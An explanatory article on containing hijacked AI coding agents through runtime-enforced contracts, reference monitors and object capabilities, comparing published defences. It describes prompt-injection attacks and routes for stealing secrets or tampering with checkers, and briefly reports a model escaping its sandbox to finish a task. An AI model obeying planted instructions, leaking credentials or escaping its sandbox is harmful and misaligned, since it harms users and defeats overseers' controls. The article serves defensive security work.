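# Containing a compromised AI agent with contracts and capabilities enforced by its runtime

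## What a compromised agent can do from inside its sandbox

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. For example, a coding agent asked to fix a bug reads the project's files, changes the code, runs the tests, and tries again if they fail. This requires access to a real machine, and anyone who takes control of the agent gains that access too. Research on containment assumes the agent has been hijacked and tries to limit the damage. Its central idea is a runtime layer, which is software or hardware that the agent cannot alter and that every action affecting the outside world must pass through. Designers disagree about what this layer should check and how much it can guarantee.

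### Model, harness and sandbox

The model on its own is only a learned function from a context to an output, as *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines it. The rest of the agent is the harness, the ordinary software that passes text to the model and dispatches its tool calls. A tool call is a structured request for an effect, such as reading a file or sending a web request. The model writes the tool's name and arguments, and the harness parses them, runs the tool, and adds the result to the text the model reads next.

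*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, credits a LangChain engineering series from early 2026 with popularising the formula "agent = model + harness". *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) notes that programmers had test harnesses before generative AI existed, and machine-learning researchers use the same word for the software that runs an evaluation.

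A sandbox is an environment in which the operating system or the hardware limits what a program can reach. It may prevent the program from opening a network connection or seeing files outside a single folder, whatever the program's code attempts. The sandbox is easily confused with the harness. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists enforcing the sandbox among the harness's duties, while OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, warns that a harness does not isolate anything by itself and that isolation depends on the environment around it. Both can be true of one product if the harness starts the sandbox and the kernel (the core of the operating system) enforces it. But OpenAI's description is safer to reason from, because limits that only the harness enforces no longer hold once an attacker controls the harness.

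Agents are usually compromised through text they read. A model receives its user's instructions and the material it works on in the same stream, so it can mistake a sentence in the material for an instruction, which is called indirect prompt injection. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, published by the company's red team in January 2026, lists the sources of these injections: malicious repositories and pull requests, project histories, the instruction files that agents read, and replies from outside tool servers. OpenAI gives the example of a developer who asks an agent to fix a parser bug in a repository whose contents tell the agent to install an unapproved dependency and disable a security test.

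Model developers have made this harder but not impossible. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in one public benchmark succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. An attacker who can plant text in many places gets many attempts. The benchmark also covers only some methods of attack. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt that included, among ordinary set-up steps, an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The company's model-level defences check for departures from what the user wants, and here the instruction came from the user.

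### Two states of compromise

Suppose a coding agent works in a project with a secret file that contains a database password and an access key. Its task is to run the project's tests and upload a report to one approved address. An attacker has planted text in the project, and the model has begun to follow it.

In the milder state, the attacker controls only the model. The model writes bad tool calls, but the harness still runs the code its programmers wrote, so if that code checks each call against a list of granted tools, the check still happens. Much prompt injection testing assumes this state. The attacker in *AgentSecBench* (2026) can write retrieved content and tool outputs, but cannot edit the defence's code or directly access the running process. The attacker in *HarnessRisk* (2026) can also supply extensions and configuration, but cannot directly call trusted tools or change protected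 state, so any harm must come through the agent's own processing.

In the more serious case, the attacker can run any code they choose inside the sandbox, and so controls the harness too. The code can change the harness's files, start a copy with the checks removed, or bypass the harness and deal directly with the operating system. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) assumes that the adversary controls the model, the agent runtime and any code the agent writes or runs, as if an injection had "succeeded completely". This is the strict meaning of "compromised agent". The assumption also covers an agent that no outsider has tampered with. This case is realistic, since Anthropic reports that its own models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task.

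A coding agent can easily go from one state to the other. NVIDIA points out that such tools execute arbitrary code by design, because an agent has to run the code it writes to see whether it works. In the example, "run the tests" is a permitted call, and the attacker may have written the tests. Whether the tests can then reach the harness depends on whether the two share a sandbox. Sometimes the attacker doesn't need the model at all. Anthropic describes three vulnerabilities in its coding agent, Claude Code, that let code run before the user had consented to anything. In the most direct case, a settings file in a freshly copied repository named a command to run at start-up, and Claude Code ran it before asking whether the user trusted the folder.

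Some threat models fall between the two. *Kairos* (2026) assumes that the attacker controls only the content the agent reads, but that the agent may execute arbitrary code, and therefore concludes that the monitor must be outside the agent's reach. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) distinguishes injected calls from injected programs and shows that a defence it calls the fence stops injected calls. If reads are covered too, the fence also stops injected programs whose writes the sandbox discards, but not programs whose writes persist, because a value left in the agent's memory can be used at a later step.

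What matters for any given protection, then, is where it runs.

| Protection | Attacker has the model only | Attacker has the harness too |
|---|---|---|
| Training and instructions that tell the model to disregard planted text | Lowers the attacker's success rate | No effect |
| List of granted tools, checked in the harness | Holds for the calls it sees | Gone |
| Approval prompt that the harness displays | Holds if the user reads it | Gone |
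| Sandbox around the commands the harness starts, with the harness outside | Holds for those commands | Gone |
| Sandbox around the whole agent, with the check in a separate process | Holds | Holds, unless the sandbox or the check has a flaw |

The entries in the middle column are weaker than they look. A check in the harness can inspect a tool call and its arguments, but NVIDIA notes that the harness cannot monitor what a program does once the call has started it. Approval prompts depend on users paying attention, and Anthropic found that users approved roughly 93% of them. The entries in the right-hand column are lost completely. Commey does not test a defence that consists only of prompting, reasoning that it offers no defence against an adversary who controls the prompt.

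Products mix the two kinds of protection. Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, was designed to run inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel. Four of the design's six main isolation mechanisms depend on that kernel. Anthropic says only the other two, which operate outside it, would survive an agent with full administrator rights inside the machine.

### What a checker has to be

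Hostile code on a developer's machine is dangerous largely because of ambient authority, the power a program has because of who runs it rather than because someone granted it for the task. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines it as authority "that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". A Unix program, for example, requests a file by name without presenting a credential, and the request succeeds or fails. Coding agents typically run their command-line tools with the user's own permissions, so the test program in the example can open the secret file, although no test needs it. This also makes the agent a confused deputy, the traditional term for a privileged program that someone without the privilege induces to act for them.

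The standard for a checker that can withstand such code is more than fifty years old. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and commissioned a panel to plan the research. The panel's report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), shifted attention from outsiders trying to get in to malicious users who already have legitimate access and can run arbitrary programs. A compromised agent is in nearly the same position. The report favoured a reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to any other program, data or device against a list of what the user or program may do. Anderson set three requirements for this mechanism.

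- It must be tamper-proof. If an attacker can change the check, its verdicts are worthless.
- It must always be invoked. Any program that escapes the check becomes part of the security apparatus, and has to meet the other two requirements itself.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case, or that it really is always invoked.

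Anderson applied these requirements to a Honeywell computer of the day. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs relied on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off, so the hardware's check was not always invoked. If the operating system itself counted as the monitor, it failed the size requirement, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. A tool check inside a harness has similar weaknesses. It may work against a steered model, but once hostile code shares its process, the check is neither tamper-proof nor always invoked.

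The trusted computing base consists of all the parts that must work correctly for the protection to hold. NIST, the American standards institute, includes hardware, firmware and software in its glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)*. Designs differ widely in what they include. Commey's has 3,164 lines of purpose-written code, but also relies on the kernel and its sandbox, the operator who writes the policy and the person who answers approval requests. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) relies on a programming language's compiler, a library, the runtime that executes the compiled code and, optionally, a local language model for classified material. Neither design includes the model that drives the agent. A small checker is easier to get right, but the kernel or compiler must also be correct, and it is far larger.

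Even a flawless reference monitor does not control where information goes after a permitted access. Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) describes a customer who gives confidential data to an untrusted program, the service. Even if the customer blocks every unauthorised access, the service may still pass the data to its owner, and the confinement problem is to prevent this. Lampson sorted the leaks into storage that the service writes and someone else reads, covert channels not intended for communication (such as the load the service places on the machine), and legitimate channels such as the bill. The owner must receive the bill, and the service can encode data in it, though a restricted format might limit this to a few bits or tens of bits. A program that keeps no memory between calls and calls no other program cannot leak, but he thought this restriction quite impractical.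 He proposed instead that the customer determine whatever goes into the legitimate and covert channels or, more easily, cap what a covert channel can carry and accept the remaining leakage. A compromised agent is in the position of the service, the attacker is in the position of its owner, and the uploaded test report is a legitimate channel like the bill.

### Five routes to the secret

The attacker in the example wants the contents of the secret file, and has five routes.

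1. Call a tool that nobody granted, for instance one that sends messages to any address.
2. Skip the tools and use the operating system directly, so that the attacker's own code opens the file and a network connection.
3. Give a permitted tool a misleading name. The agent asks to read a file that sounds harmless, and the name leads to the secret.
4. Hide the secret in the approved upload, and collect it at the other end.
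5. Tamper with the checker: change its policy, forge an approval or cut the log.

A steered model can try the ungranted-tool, misleading-name and hidden-secret attacks even when the harness is sound. Using the operating system directly or tampering normally requires running code in the sandbox, and both attack Anderson's first two requirements. Commey tested 74 scripted attacks against a broker, a trusted process that decides on the agent's requests and performs the permitted ones itself. When the agent had no sandbox, the broker stopped none of the attacks that bypassed it.

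A misleading name can lead the checker to approve the wrong thing even when it is intact and runs every time. Commey cites a disclosed flaw in which six coding assistants wrote to an apparent project file that was actually a link to a file in the user's home directory. The approval dialogs showed the name of the link. In a related trick, the agent writes an inert-looking file into the project, and the developer's editor later executes it outside any sandbox.

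The execution layer has to allow the approved upload, or the agent cannot do its job. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) argues that an injected model gains nothing if the layer refuses the action regardless of intent, which is right, but only for actions the layer refuses. *Kairos* similarly criticizes isolation for limiting where effects can reach but not what the agent does with the access it has. Commey excludes secrets encoded into permitted traffic from his guarantee.

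A compromised agent can also do harm without using any of the five routes, for example by damaging the project it is working on or giving its user a false report. *Kairos* does not cover harm caused by the agent's reply alone, and NVIDIA leaves it to the user to judge manipulated output.

There are four main positions on what the runtime layer should be. The first is that the operator should declare what the agent may do in a machine-readable behavioural contract, fixed before the run, and the layer should check every tool call against it. The second, the object-capability position, is that the agent's code should start with no power and receive only unforgeable references, each of which both names a resource and carries the right to use it. The third is to treat everything on the agent's machine as compromised and put the decisions, credentials and network controls where code on that machine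 cannot reach them. The fourth is that the layer must track the data itself and the purpose for which the user released it, because a permitted call to a permitted address can still leak a secret.

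## The case for a declared contract checked at every tool call

Behavioural contracts rely on a developer being able to list what a job needs before the agent starts. For example, an agent that runs a project's tests and uploads the report needs the project's files, the test runner and one network address. An ordinary program then compares each tool call with that list. If planted text hijacks the model, the model can still issue any tool call, but doing so doesn't change the program or the list, which was written before the agent read the text.

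The comparison is deterministic, so the same call in the same circumstances always gets the same result. An attacker who gets a hundred attempts at a model will sometimes succeed, as the results for Claude Opus 4.7 showed, but a rule that refuses a call will refuse it every time. The contract's author does not have to foresee the attack, because the check refuses any call the contract does not allow. People can also review a contract before the run, which they cannot do with a model's judgement.

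ElBendary (2026), in *Agentic AI Containment Architecture for Security Hardening*, designs a whole multi-agent system on this principle. Agents only propose decisions. One verifier checks the preconditions of an operation, an actor agent carries it out, and another verifier checks the outcome, in a cycle called Propose-Verify-Act-Verify. Each verifier works from one contract, and a mismatch between the two goes straight to a human. Structural and process checks must be deterministic code with no language model, although models may interpret text and raise alarms alongside them. ElBendary also distinguishes least privilege, which limits what an agent can reach, from least agency, which limits what it may decide without verification. An agent with access to a single database may still have complete discretion over what it does there. ElBendary supports the design with informal correctness arguments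 but does not present them as proofs.

Vetting each tool at installation, though simpler, misses what tools can do in combination. *Compositional Exploits in Autonomous Coding Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes one tool that audits configuration files and writes its findings to a scratch file, and another that posts a file's contents to a team's web address. Each is harmless alone, but an agent that runs one after the other can leak the project's credentials. Five scanners examined the study's 32 tools one at a time and flagged none. Unprotected agents completed 72.9% to 84.5% of the attacks built from those tools, and the newest of the three Gemini models completed the most.

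### What goes into a contract

The simplest contract is a manifest, a list of permissions like the one an Android app declares. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) introduces manifests for servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's 2024 standard for connecting agents to tools. Many of these servers run on the user's machine with all the user's permissions. An AgentBound manifest describes the server's purpose and lists the permissions it needs from a set of 18, which includes reading files, deleting files, running system commands, opening outgoing connections and reading environment variables (settings that a program inherits when it starts, often including access keys). A server that fetches web pages, for example, needs only permission to open outgoing connections.

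The manifest lists only kinds of access, such as "read files" or "outgoing connections". Before a run, the user limits these to a particular folder and a particular address. If the agent requests a kind of permission that the manifest lacks, AgentBound aborts. Otherwise it starts the server in a container, a sandbox that shares the host's kernel. Only the approved folders are available inside the container, and a firewall blocks every address the user hasn't approved.

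Shah and Kathrotia's defence, CompGuard, uses more specific contracts. Each contract lists a tool's entry points (the ways the agent may start it), the file paths it may use, the network domains it may contact and the environment keys it may read. Before registering the tool, CompGuard scans its code for undeclared ways of running other programs, then seals the contract with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the text. To keep permissions from accumulating over a long session, CompGuard grants each tool a lease for a single call and allows only one active lease at a time. When the call ends, the supervisor revokes the lease and kills the tool's processes.

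Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, extends the contract from access to conduct. The model is design by contract, a method from software engineering in which each component states what it requires and what it will maintain. Bhardwaj's contract is a tuple C = (P, I, G, R):

- P, the preconditions, must hold before the agent starts.
- I, the invariants, apply to the agent's state at every step, for example that it has disclosed no personal data.
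- G, the governance constraints, apply to each action, for example a spending limit or a ban on a tool.
- R, the recovery mechanism, assigns corrective actions to violations.

Invariants and governance constraints are either hard or soft. A single violation of a hard constraint breaches the contract, but the agent may briefly break a soft one if it recovers. An agent satisfies the contract to the degree (p, δ, k) if two conditions each hold with probability at least p. The first is that the agent meets every hard constraint throughout the session. The second is that whenever the share of soft constraints it meets falls below 1 − δ, the share returns to at least that level within k steps.

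Bhardwaj justifies recovery with a calculation. If an agent complies at each step with probability q, independently of the other steps, it complies throughout T steps with probability q^T. If recovery repairs a violation with probability r, the chance that no violation goes unrepaired is at least 1 − T(1 − q)(1 − r). With q = 0.99, T = 100 and r = 0.95, the agent has about a 37% chance of complying throughout and at least a 95% chance of leaving no violation unrepaired. The calculation suits lapses such as an unprofessional tone, but not attacks, because the steps are not independent when an attacker chooses which one to attack, and the attacker needs to succeed only once. Recovery also cannot take back a password that has left the machine. For containment, the useful parts of this contract are the hard constraints, provided the software refuses a forbidden action before it happens.

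### A contract for the test-and-upload job

A contract for the running example could look like this. The notation is informal, but each line is something that the published designs can express or that a checker can count.

```
task:         run the project's tests and upload the report
before start: the developer has approved this version of the contract
programs:     the project's test runner, for at most 10 minutes
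read:         the project folder, except the secret file
write:        the report folder and a scratch folder
network:      one upload to the approved address,
              report file only, at most 200 kB
environment:  language and path settings only
otherwise:    refuse
recovery:     after three refusals, stop and alert the developer
```

The check then handles each request in six steps.

1. **Parse.** The checker converts the request into a fixed structure: an operation, an object and arguments. It refuses requests with unknown or malformed fields, because a field that the checker ignores may still affect the program that carries out the request.
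2. **Normalise.** It reduces every path and address to one standard form, so that two spellings of the same file get the same verdict. Attackers target this step with misleading names.
3. **Match.** It compares the request with the rules, including those that depend on earlier requests, such as the limit of one upload. Exclusions override permissions, so the secret file stays closed although it is in the project folder.
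4. **Default deny.** If no rule permits the request, the checker refuses it.
5. **Perform.** A trusted component carries out exactly the request that the checker approved, in its normalised form, so that the agent cannot swap in a different one after approval.
6. **Record.** The checker logs the request, the decision and the rule behind it, and updates its counters.

Suppose the planted text instructs the model to read the secret file. The checker parses the request, normalises its path, finds that it matches the excluded file, and refuses the call. The model then tries to upload the whole project folder to the attacker's address. The contract has no rule for that address, so the checker refuses the upload by default. The model then makes a call to run the tests, which the contract permits. But the attacker may have written the tests, and the test code can open the secret file without making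 another tool call.

A check on tool calls alone would therefore leave the "read" line of this contract unenforced. Ordinary tools create the same gap. In *AgentBouncer*, Joos and Pradel (2026) tested a tool that checked a code patch, as described, but also deleted a system file. Neither the request nor the tool's reply showed the deletion. The contract also has to cover system calls, the requests a running program makes to the kernel for every file or connection. CompGuard translates its rules into restrictions enforced by two Linux kernel features, Landlock and seccomp, which apply to the tool and any program it starts. It sends network traffic through a local proxy, which checks the destination's name against the permitted domains.

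### What a monitor that can only refuse is able to enforce

Checking each tool call against a contract cannot enforce every requirement, however carefully someone writes the contract. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it when the next step would break the policy. Such a monitor has a record only of the steps so far, not of future steps or what the program would have done in other runs. It can therefore enforce a policy only if, for every forbidden run, it can tell at some definite step that no continuation could make the run acceptable.

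Let P be the set of permitted runs. P is a safety property if every forbidden run σ has a step i such that the first i steps of σ, followed by any sequence of steps τ, are also outside P. Informally, a safety property requires that something bad never happens. Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only safety properties, and they cannot enforce all of them. For example, a limit on how long a program may wait is a safety property, but a monitor cannot enforce it because it cannot stop time from passing.

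Schneider described such policies with security automata. An automaton has states and a rule for moving between them at each step of the program. If the rule provides no move for a step, the monitor halts the program before the step takes effect. The requirement "no network request after reading the secret file" needs two states, one for before the file is read and one for after.

| Current state | Program reads the secret file | Program makes a network request | Any other step |
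|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (start) | Move to Exposed | Stay in Clean | Stay in Clean |
| Exposed | Stay in Exposed | No move: halt | Stay in Exposed |

In the running example, the agent starts in Clean. When the planted test code reads the secret file, the automaton moves to Exposed. The agent then tries to upload the report, but the table has no move for an upload from Exposed, so the monitor halts the agent even though the address is on the approved list. The monitor does not have to determine whether the report contains the secret. But if the monitor receives only tool calls and no system calls, the whole test run counts as "any other step", the state stays Clean, and the upload goes out.

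A monitor of this kind cannot enforce the requirement that the agent eventually upload the report. However long the agent has waited, it might still upload the report at the next step, so halting is never justified and would itself prevent the upload. Bhardwaj's recovery window sets a deadline for such requirements, which makes failure detectable. Halting still cannot produce the missing action, so Bhardwaj's software prompts the model again.

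For containment, it matters more that the upload reveal nothing about the secret. The upload reveals something if a different password would have produced a different report. Checking this requires comparing runs, and the monitor observes only one. The automaton in the table therefore enforces a stricter rule. Under that rule, a job that needed the database password to run its tests could never upload its report, even if the report revealed nothing about the password.

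### How the contracts performed against attacks

Bühler and colleagues first tested AgentBound on a server they had written to steal an SSH key, a login credential. Without protection, the server read the key and sent it out. With the network blocked, it could read the key but not send it, and with the full manifest enforced, it could not read the key. They then ran 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. AgentBound stopped eight of these attacks outright and one in part. The other five stayed within their permissions or did not touch system resources. In one of these five, a tool's description told the agent to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made with a second tool, and the second tool still contacted only an address on its allowed list. The researchers wrote the manifests for ten of the 14 servers by hand during testing, so the results show how well AgentBound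 works when manifests are closely fitted to the servers.

The protection costs little time. AgentBound added 0.6 milliseconds or less to an average operation, and a few hundred milliseconds when a server started.

Shah and Kathrotia's evaluation is larger and closer to the running example, because its attacks chain permitted tools. CompGuard blocked every attack that reached a protected target. By a stricter measure, at most 0.8% of runs showed any trace of an attack's effect. These traces appeared because CompGuard does part of its monitoring while the tool is running. In one run, a tool wrote 18 bytes of a planted marker to a listener on the same machine before the supervisor killed the tool. Nothing left the machine, but the case shows why a checker should decide on a request before anything carries it out.

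Shah and Kathrotia also tested text filters on tool calls without the kernel rules, to find out what the rules contributed. The filters reduced the attacks' average success rate only from 79.6% to 66.9%. Almost all of the reduction came from attempts to plant code in Git hooks, scripts that the version-control program Git runs automatically, where a filter can look for a fixed location. Attacks that ran commands through a shell succeeded in 19 of 30 tasks with the filter, up from 17 without it, because the model disguised a command after the filter refused it. This increase is too small to show that the filter helped the attacker, but the filter clearly did not stop the attacks. With the kernel rules in place, no shell attacks succeeded.

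Bhardwaj's experiments are less directly relevant to containment. The software found every violation in 200 synthetic scenarios, but these were prewritten traces with labelled violations, so the result shows only that the software implements the contract language correctly. Another 1,980 sessions used live models acting as financial advisers. The agents under contract received the rules in their prompts, and a GPT-4o-mini model judged whether each reply complied. The software responded to a soft violation by prompting the agent again, at most once per turn, and logged hard violations without acting on them.

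In the main comparison, across seven models, agents met 97.3% of the hard constraints with the contract and 96.1% without it. The model judging compliance also found about six soft violations per session with the contract and 0.1 without it. Bhardwaj concludes that contracts make violations visible. That is hard to accept, because the software scored both groups against the same constraints, so a lack of monitoring cannot explain the lower count without a contract. The experiment also does not test the deterministic check that the case for contracts relies on, because a model judged compliance and nothing blocked hard violations.

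### Contracts that are hard to write, out of date or too broad

Language models can draft these contracts, which reduces the work that critics object to. Bühler and colleagues used them to generate contracts, called manifests, for 296 popular MCP servers, at a cost of about $99 for two complete sets. One model read each server's code and documentation and drafted five manifests, and another merged them. The researchers sent 96 of the results to the servers' maintainers, but 74% received no response. The reported accuracy of 80.9% appears to come from a small sample, with 17 acceptances out of 21 verdicts. In a more informative check, two of the researchers wrote manifests for 48 servers themselves, taking about 20 minutes each, and the generated versions agreed with theirs on 787 of 816 individual permissions. In 23 of the 29 disagreements, the generator had left out a permission that the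 human included. Such omissions are easier to catch under default deny because they break a function, while an unnecessary permission goes unnoticed and gives an attacker more room to act.

ElBendary answers the same objection by arguing that businesses already write down the inputs, preconditions and failure conditions of their operations when they commission software, and that a language model can draft contracts from this material for deterministic validation and human approval. This is plausible for a recurring business process, but a developer who gives an agent a different job every hour has no such documents. AgentBound asks that developer to approve folders and addresses at the start of a run, which has the usual weakness of approval prompts.

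Contracts also go out of date. ElBendary's verifiers accept only the contract whose hash they were built with and stop execution on any mismatch, so replacing a contract means rebuilding its verifier. This prevents anyone from quietly substituting another contract, but it doesn't detect when the approved one no longer fits the job. ElBendary acknowledges that outdated or incorrect rules can spread errors through the whole system. Under default deny, a tool that needs a new permission fails until someone updates the contract, but nothing fails when a tool stops needing a permission, so the unused permission remains.

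The more serious weakness is overly broad permissions. In the generated manifests, 83.1% of servers needed outgoing connections and 79.6% needed to read environment variables, so at least 62% needed both. Together, these permissions are enough to read an access key and send it out. Narrower permissions would reduce this risk. One maintainer asked for access to named variables only, and AgentBound prompts the user to name them at run time. CompGuard goes further and gives each tool a filtered view of configuration files, containing only the keys in its contract. Even narrower permissions must still allow the approved upload, though, because the job needs it.

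### Letting a model decide during the run

Joos and Pradel argue that a fixed policy for software engineering will always be too loose or too tight, because the same action can be necessary in one task and malicious in another. Appending a line to the user's shell configuration file is reasonable if the task is to change the search path, but suspicious if the task is to edit a README. AgentBouncer therefore intercepts system calls before the kernel executes them and asks a language model, the arbiter, about the unclear ones. The arbiter receives the user's task, the tool call, the agent's stated reason and the requested access. It refuses any unsafe access, and it requires more certainty that an access is safe when the need for it is less clear.

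A model could not judge every call, because an average task involved 28,167 decisions. A fixed profile of 60 permitted patterns settled 96.7% of them, and earlier decisions in the same run settled nearly all the rest, leaving an average of 7.8 for the arbiter. In 340 attacks on a coding agent, AgentBouncer cut the attack success rate from 99.4% to 10.6%. Without an attack, the agent solved 72.9% of its tasks with AgentBouncer and 71.5% without it. The protection added 47 seconds and about a third of a cent per task.

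Joos and Pradel also removed the arbiter, so that the system refused everything outside the fixed profile. No attack succeeded, but the share of tasks solved fell to 8.2%. This is the best evidence against fixed contracts, but it is weaker than it looks, because the profile was the same for every task and did not let the agent write to the repository whose bugs it was supposed to fix. Any contract written for the job would include that permission. CompGuard gives agents write access to most of the project, and they solved 98 of 100 ordinary development tasks with it, compared with 91 without it. They solved more because early refusals cut short unproductive attempts that would otherwise have run out of turns. Joos and Pradel accept that a static policy may be enough for tasks with a known, fixed pattern. Running tests and uploading a report is such a task, but open-ended bug fixing is harder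 to describe in advance.

The arbiter's flexibility also brings back the weakness that contracts were meant to remove, because the arbiter reads text that an attacker can influence. Attacks that planted text in the task description succeeded 14.1% of the time, compared with 7.1% for the others. Most of the 36 successful attacks were ambiguous steps, such as reading a possibly sensitive file, and none succeeded in 11 of the 17 attack categories. But the arbiter is a model, so an attacker with many attempts can look for requests it misjudges. The two approaches can be combined, because AgentBouncer's fixed profile accepts refusals as well as permissions, and a request that matches a refusal never reaches the arbiter. Joos and Pradel used no such refusals in their tests, but an operator could use them to set the outer limits of a job and leave the cases within those limits to the model.

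### Which designs need an intact harness

All of these systems are meant to withstand a model that follows planted instructions, or tools that misbehave. They differ in how much of the surrounding software must remain uncompromised.

| Design | What it restricts | What must remain intact |
|---|---|---|
| AgentBound | Each tool server, in its own container | The agent, which requests the user's consent and starts each server in its container |
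| Agent Behavioral Contracts | The agent's replies and actions, through a library called from the agent's own loop | The harness, which must call the library at every step |
| CompGuard | The processes of each tool call, through the kernel | The supervisor that issues leases, and the kernel |
| AgentBouncer | System calls and network requests made by tools | The harness, which reports the tool call and the agent's reason, and the kernel |
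| ElBendary's architecture | The decisions each agent may take | The verifiers and the orchestrator, with sandboxing left to another layer |

The four systems differ in how well they contain hostile test code. Bhardwaj's library offers no protection if the code runs in the same process. AgentBound confines the code if it runs inside a tool server, but not if the harness runs it directly. AgentBouncer's prototype runs tools in a separate container from the agent, so test code cannot reach the harness from there. CompGuard's kernel rules apply to any program that a tool starts, including test code.

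None of the four implemented systems' threat models includes an attacker who already controls the harness. Bühler and colleagues assume that the agent behaves as intended, and Joos and Pradel assume that nobody has modified the agent. Shah and Kathrotia distrust the model but trust the supervisor, so CompGuard can withstand a compromised harness only if the supervisor runs where the harness cannot alter it. An operator can move the check to a separate process or machine without changing the contract.

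## The case for object capabilities

A contract checker must approve or reject every request, and a compromised agent can request anything. Object capabilities make most of those requests impossible, because a program can act only through references it has received. Without a reference to the secret file, the agent's code cannot express a request for it, so no checker can wrongly approve one. An attacker who takes over the agent gains only the references it holds.

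### A name is not a permission

The term "capability" dates from 1966, when Dennis and Van Horn, in *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations*, described a hypothetical supervisor, the core of an operating system that runs several programs at once. According to *Early Capability Architectures*, a history of the first such systems, Dennis and Van Horn's design used one mechanism for sharing, protection, debugging and naming objects. The supervisor kept a list of capabilities for each computation, and a program picked one by its position in the list. A program could supply any number, but the number was useless unless the supervisor had put a capability at that position.

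Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes the incident that convinced him such a mechanism was necessary. It happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could give the company's compiler the name of a file to receive debugging output. The compiler had permission to write to the system's billing file, but users did not. When a user gave the name of the billing file, the operating system checked whether the compiler could write there, found that it could, and let it overwrite the bills.

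Every part of the system had worked as designed. UT Austin's *The Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides on the case, points out that the compiler had two sources of authority. The file name it received did not indicate which to use. With capabilities, the user would have passed the compiler an open reference to a file, and a user who couldn't write to the billing file could not have passed such a reference to it. A coding agent that opens a file named in planted text is in the same position as the compiler.

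Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* (2003) compares two ways of copying a file in Unix. `cp` receives two file names as text and opens the files itself, so it needs permission to open any file the user might name. `cat` can do the same job with two files that the user's shell has already opened, and needs no other access. Miller and Shapiro argue that capability systems differ from today's mainly in removing the first arrangement, since the second already exists.

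### How a program obtains a reference

In Miller and Shapiro's model, a running system is a graph. Its nodes are objects, each a combination of code and private state, and its edges are references. An object can affect another only by sending it a message along a reference. There are four ways to come to hold one:

- The person who sets up the system gives the object a reference before anything runs.
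- The object creates another object, and receives the only reference to it.
- The object's creator gives it some of the creator's own references when it is born.
- Another object, which already holds references to both parties, sends it one in a message.

Miller and Shapiro summarise these rules as "only connectivity begets connectivity". Two parts of the graph with no link between them can never acquire one, because no object can reach both to connect them. An operator can therefore draw the graph once, at the start, and follow its links to set a limit on what an agent can ever reach, whatever the agent's code does.

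The rules hold only if the programming language prevents code from forging a reference, looking inside another object's private state, or communicating through variables that every part of the program shares. C++ fails because it lets code turn any number into a pointer, and Java fails because its static variables are shared. Linux "capabilities" do not meet the definition either. *Objects as secure capabilities* (Duffy, 2015), an account of the experimental operating system Midori, describes them as finer-grained than the usual permissions but still closer to those than to true capabilities.

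Miller and Shapiro use the model to answer Lampson's confinement problem. They compare the untrusted program to a pocket calculator from a manufacturer the customer doubts. The customer can safely enter financial data because no wires lead out of the box. In software, the manufacturer supplies only code and the customer supplies every reference the code starts with, so the customer can be sure that the code has no reference leading back to the manufacturer. The solution covers overt communication but not covert channels.

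*Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) turned these ideas into a general framework for programs that different people have written separately. These programs have to cooperate but may damage each other when they do. The framework aims to allow the interactions that cooperation needs while keeping the hazards small, which is also what someone wants when giving an agent access to a project.

### The upload job with one reference

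In the running example, trusted set-up code holds a reference to the whole network. It uses this reference to build a much weaker one, and gives the agent only the weaker one.

```
function make_upload(network, address):
    state = "ready"

    function upload_report(text):
        if state is not "ready" or size(text) > 200 kB:
            refuse
        state = "used"
        network.send(address, text)

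    function revoke():
        state = "revoked"

    return (upload_report, revoke)

(upload_report, revoke) = make_upload(network, approved_address)
start(agent_code, [upload_report])
```

The agent can call `upload_report` once, with some text. It can't choose another address, because the function does not accept an address. It also can't use a misleading path to send the secret file, because the function takes text and the agent has no function for opening files. The contract checker's normalising step is therefore unnecessary here.

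Capability designers call this narrowing *attenuation*. The function `upload_report` is an attenuated form of `network`, limited to one address, one use and 200 kB. A read-only view of the project folder that omits the secret file would be an attenuated form of access to that folder. The agent can attenuate its references further before passing them to a helper, without anyone's permission.

The second function, `revoke`, stays with the set-up code. A plain reference lasts as long as its holder keeps it, which led some critics to claim that capability systems cannot withdraw access. Miller and Shapiro answer with the caretaker, a pattern that David Redell published in 1974. The owner hands over a forwarding object that passes each message to the real one, and keeps a switch that stops the forwarding. After the owner uses the switch, the holder still has a reference to the forwarder, but it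 no longer does anything. The critics had looked only at who holds which reference, which revocation does not change, and not at what the holder can do with it.

As Miller and Shapiro acknowledge, a simple forwarder works only if the object behind it never gives out a direct reference to itself. Suppose the agent holds a revocable view of the project folder and asks it for a file. If the file object has a method that returns its parent folder, the agent can use that method to get the real folder, and will still have it after the owner revokes the view. A *membrane* prevents this by wrapping every reference that passes through it in either direction. The file and its parent folder both come back wrapped, and the owner can revoke all the wrapped references at once, though this cannot take back text the agent has already read.

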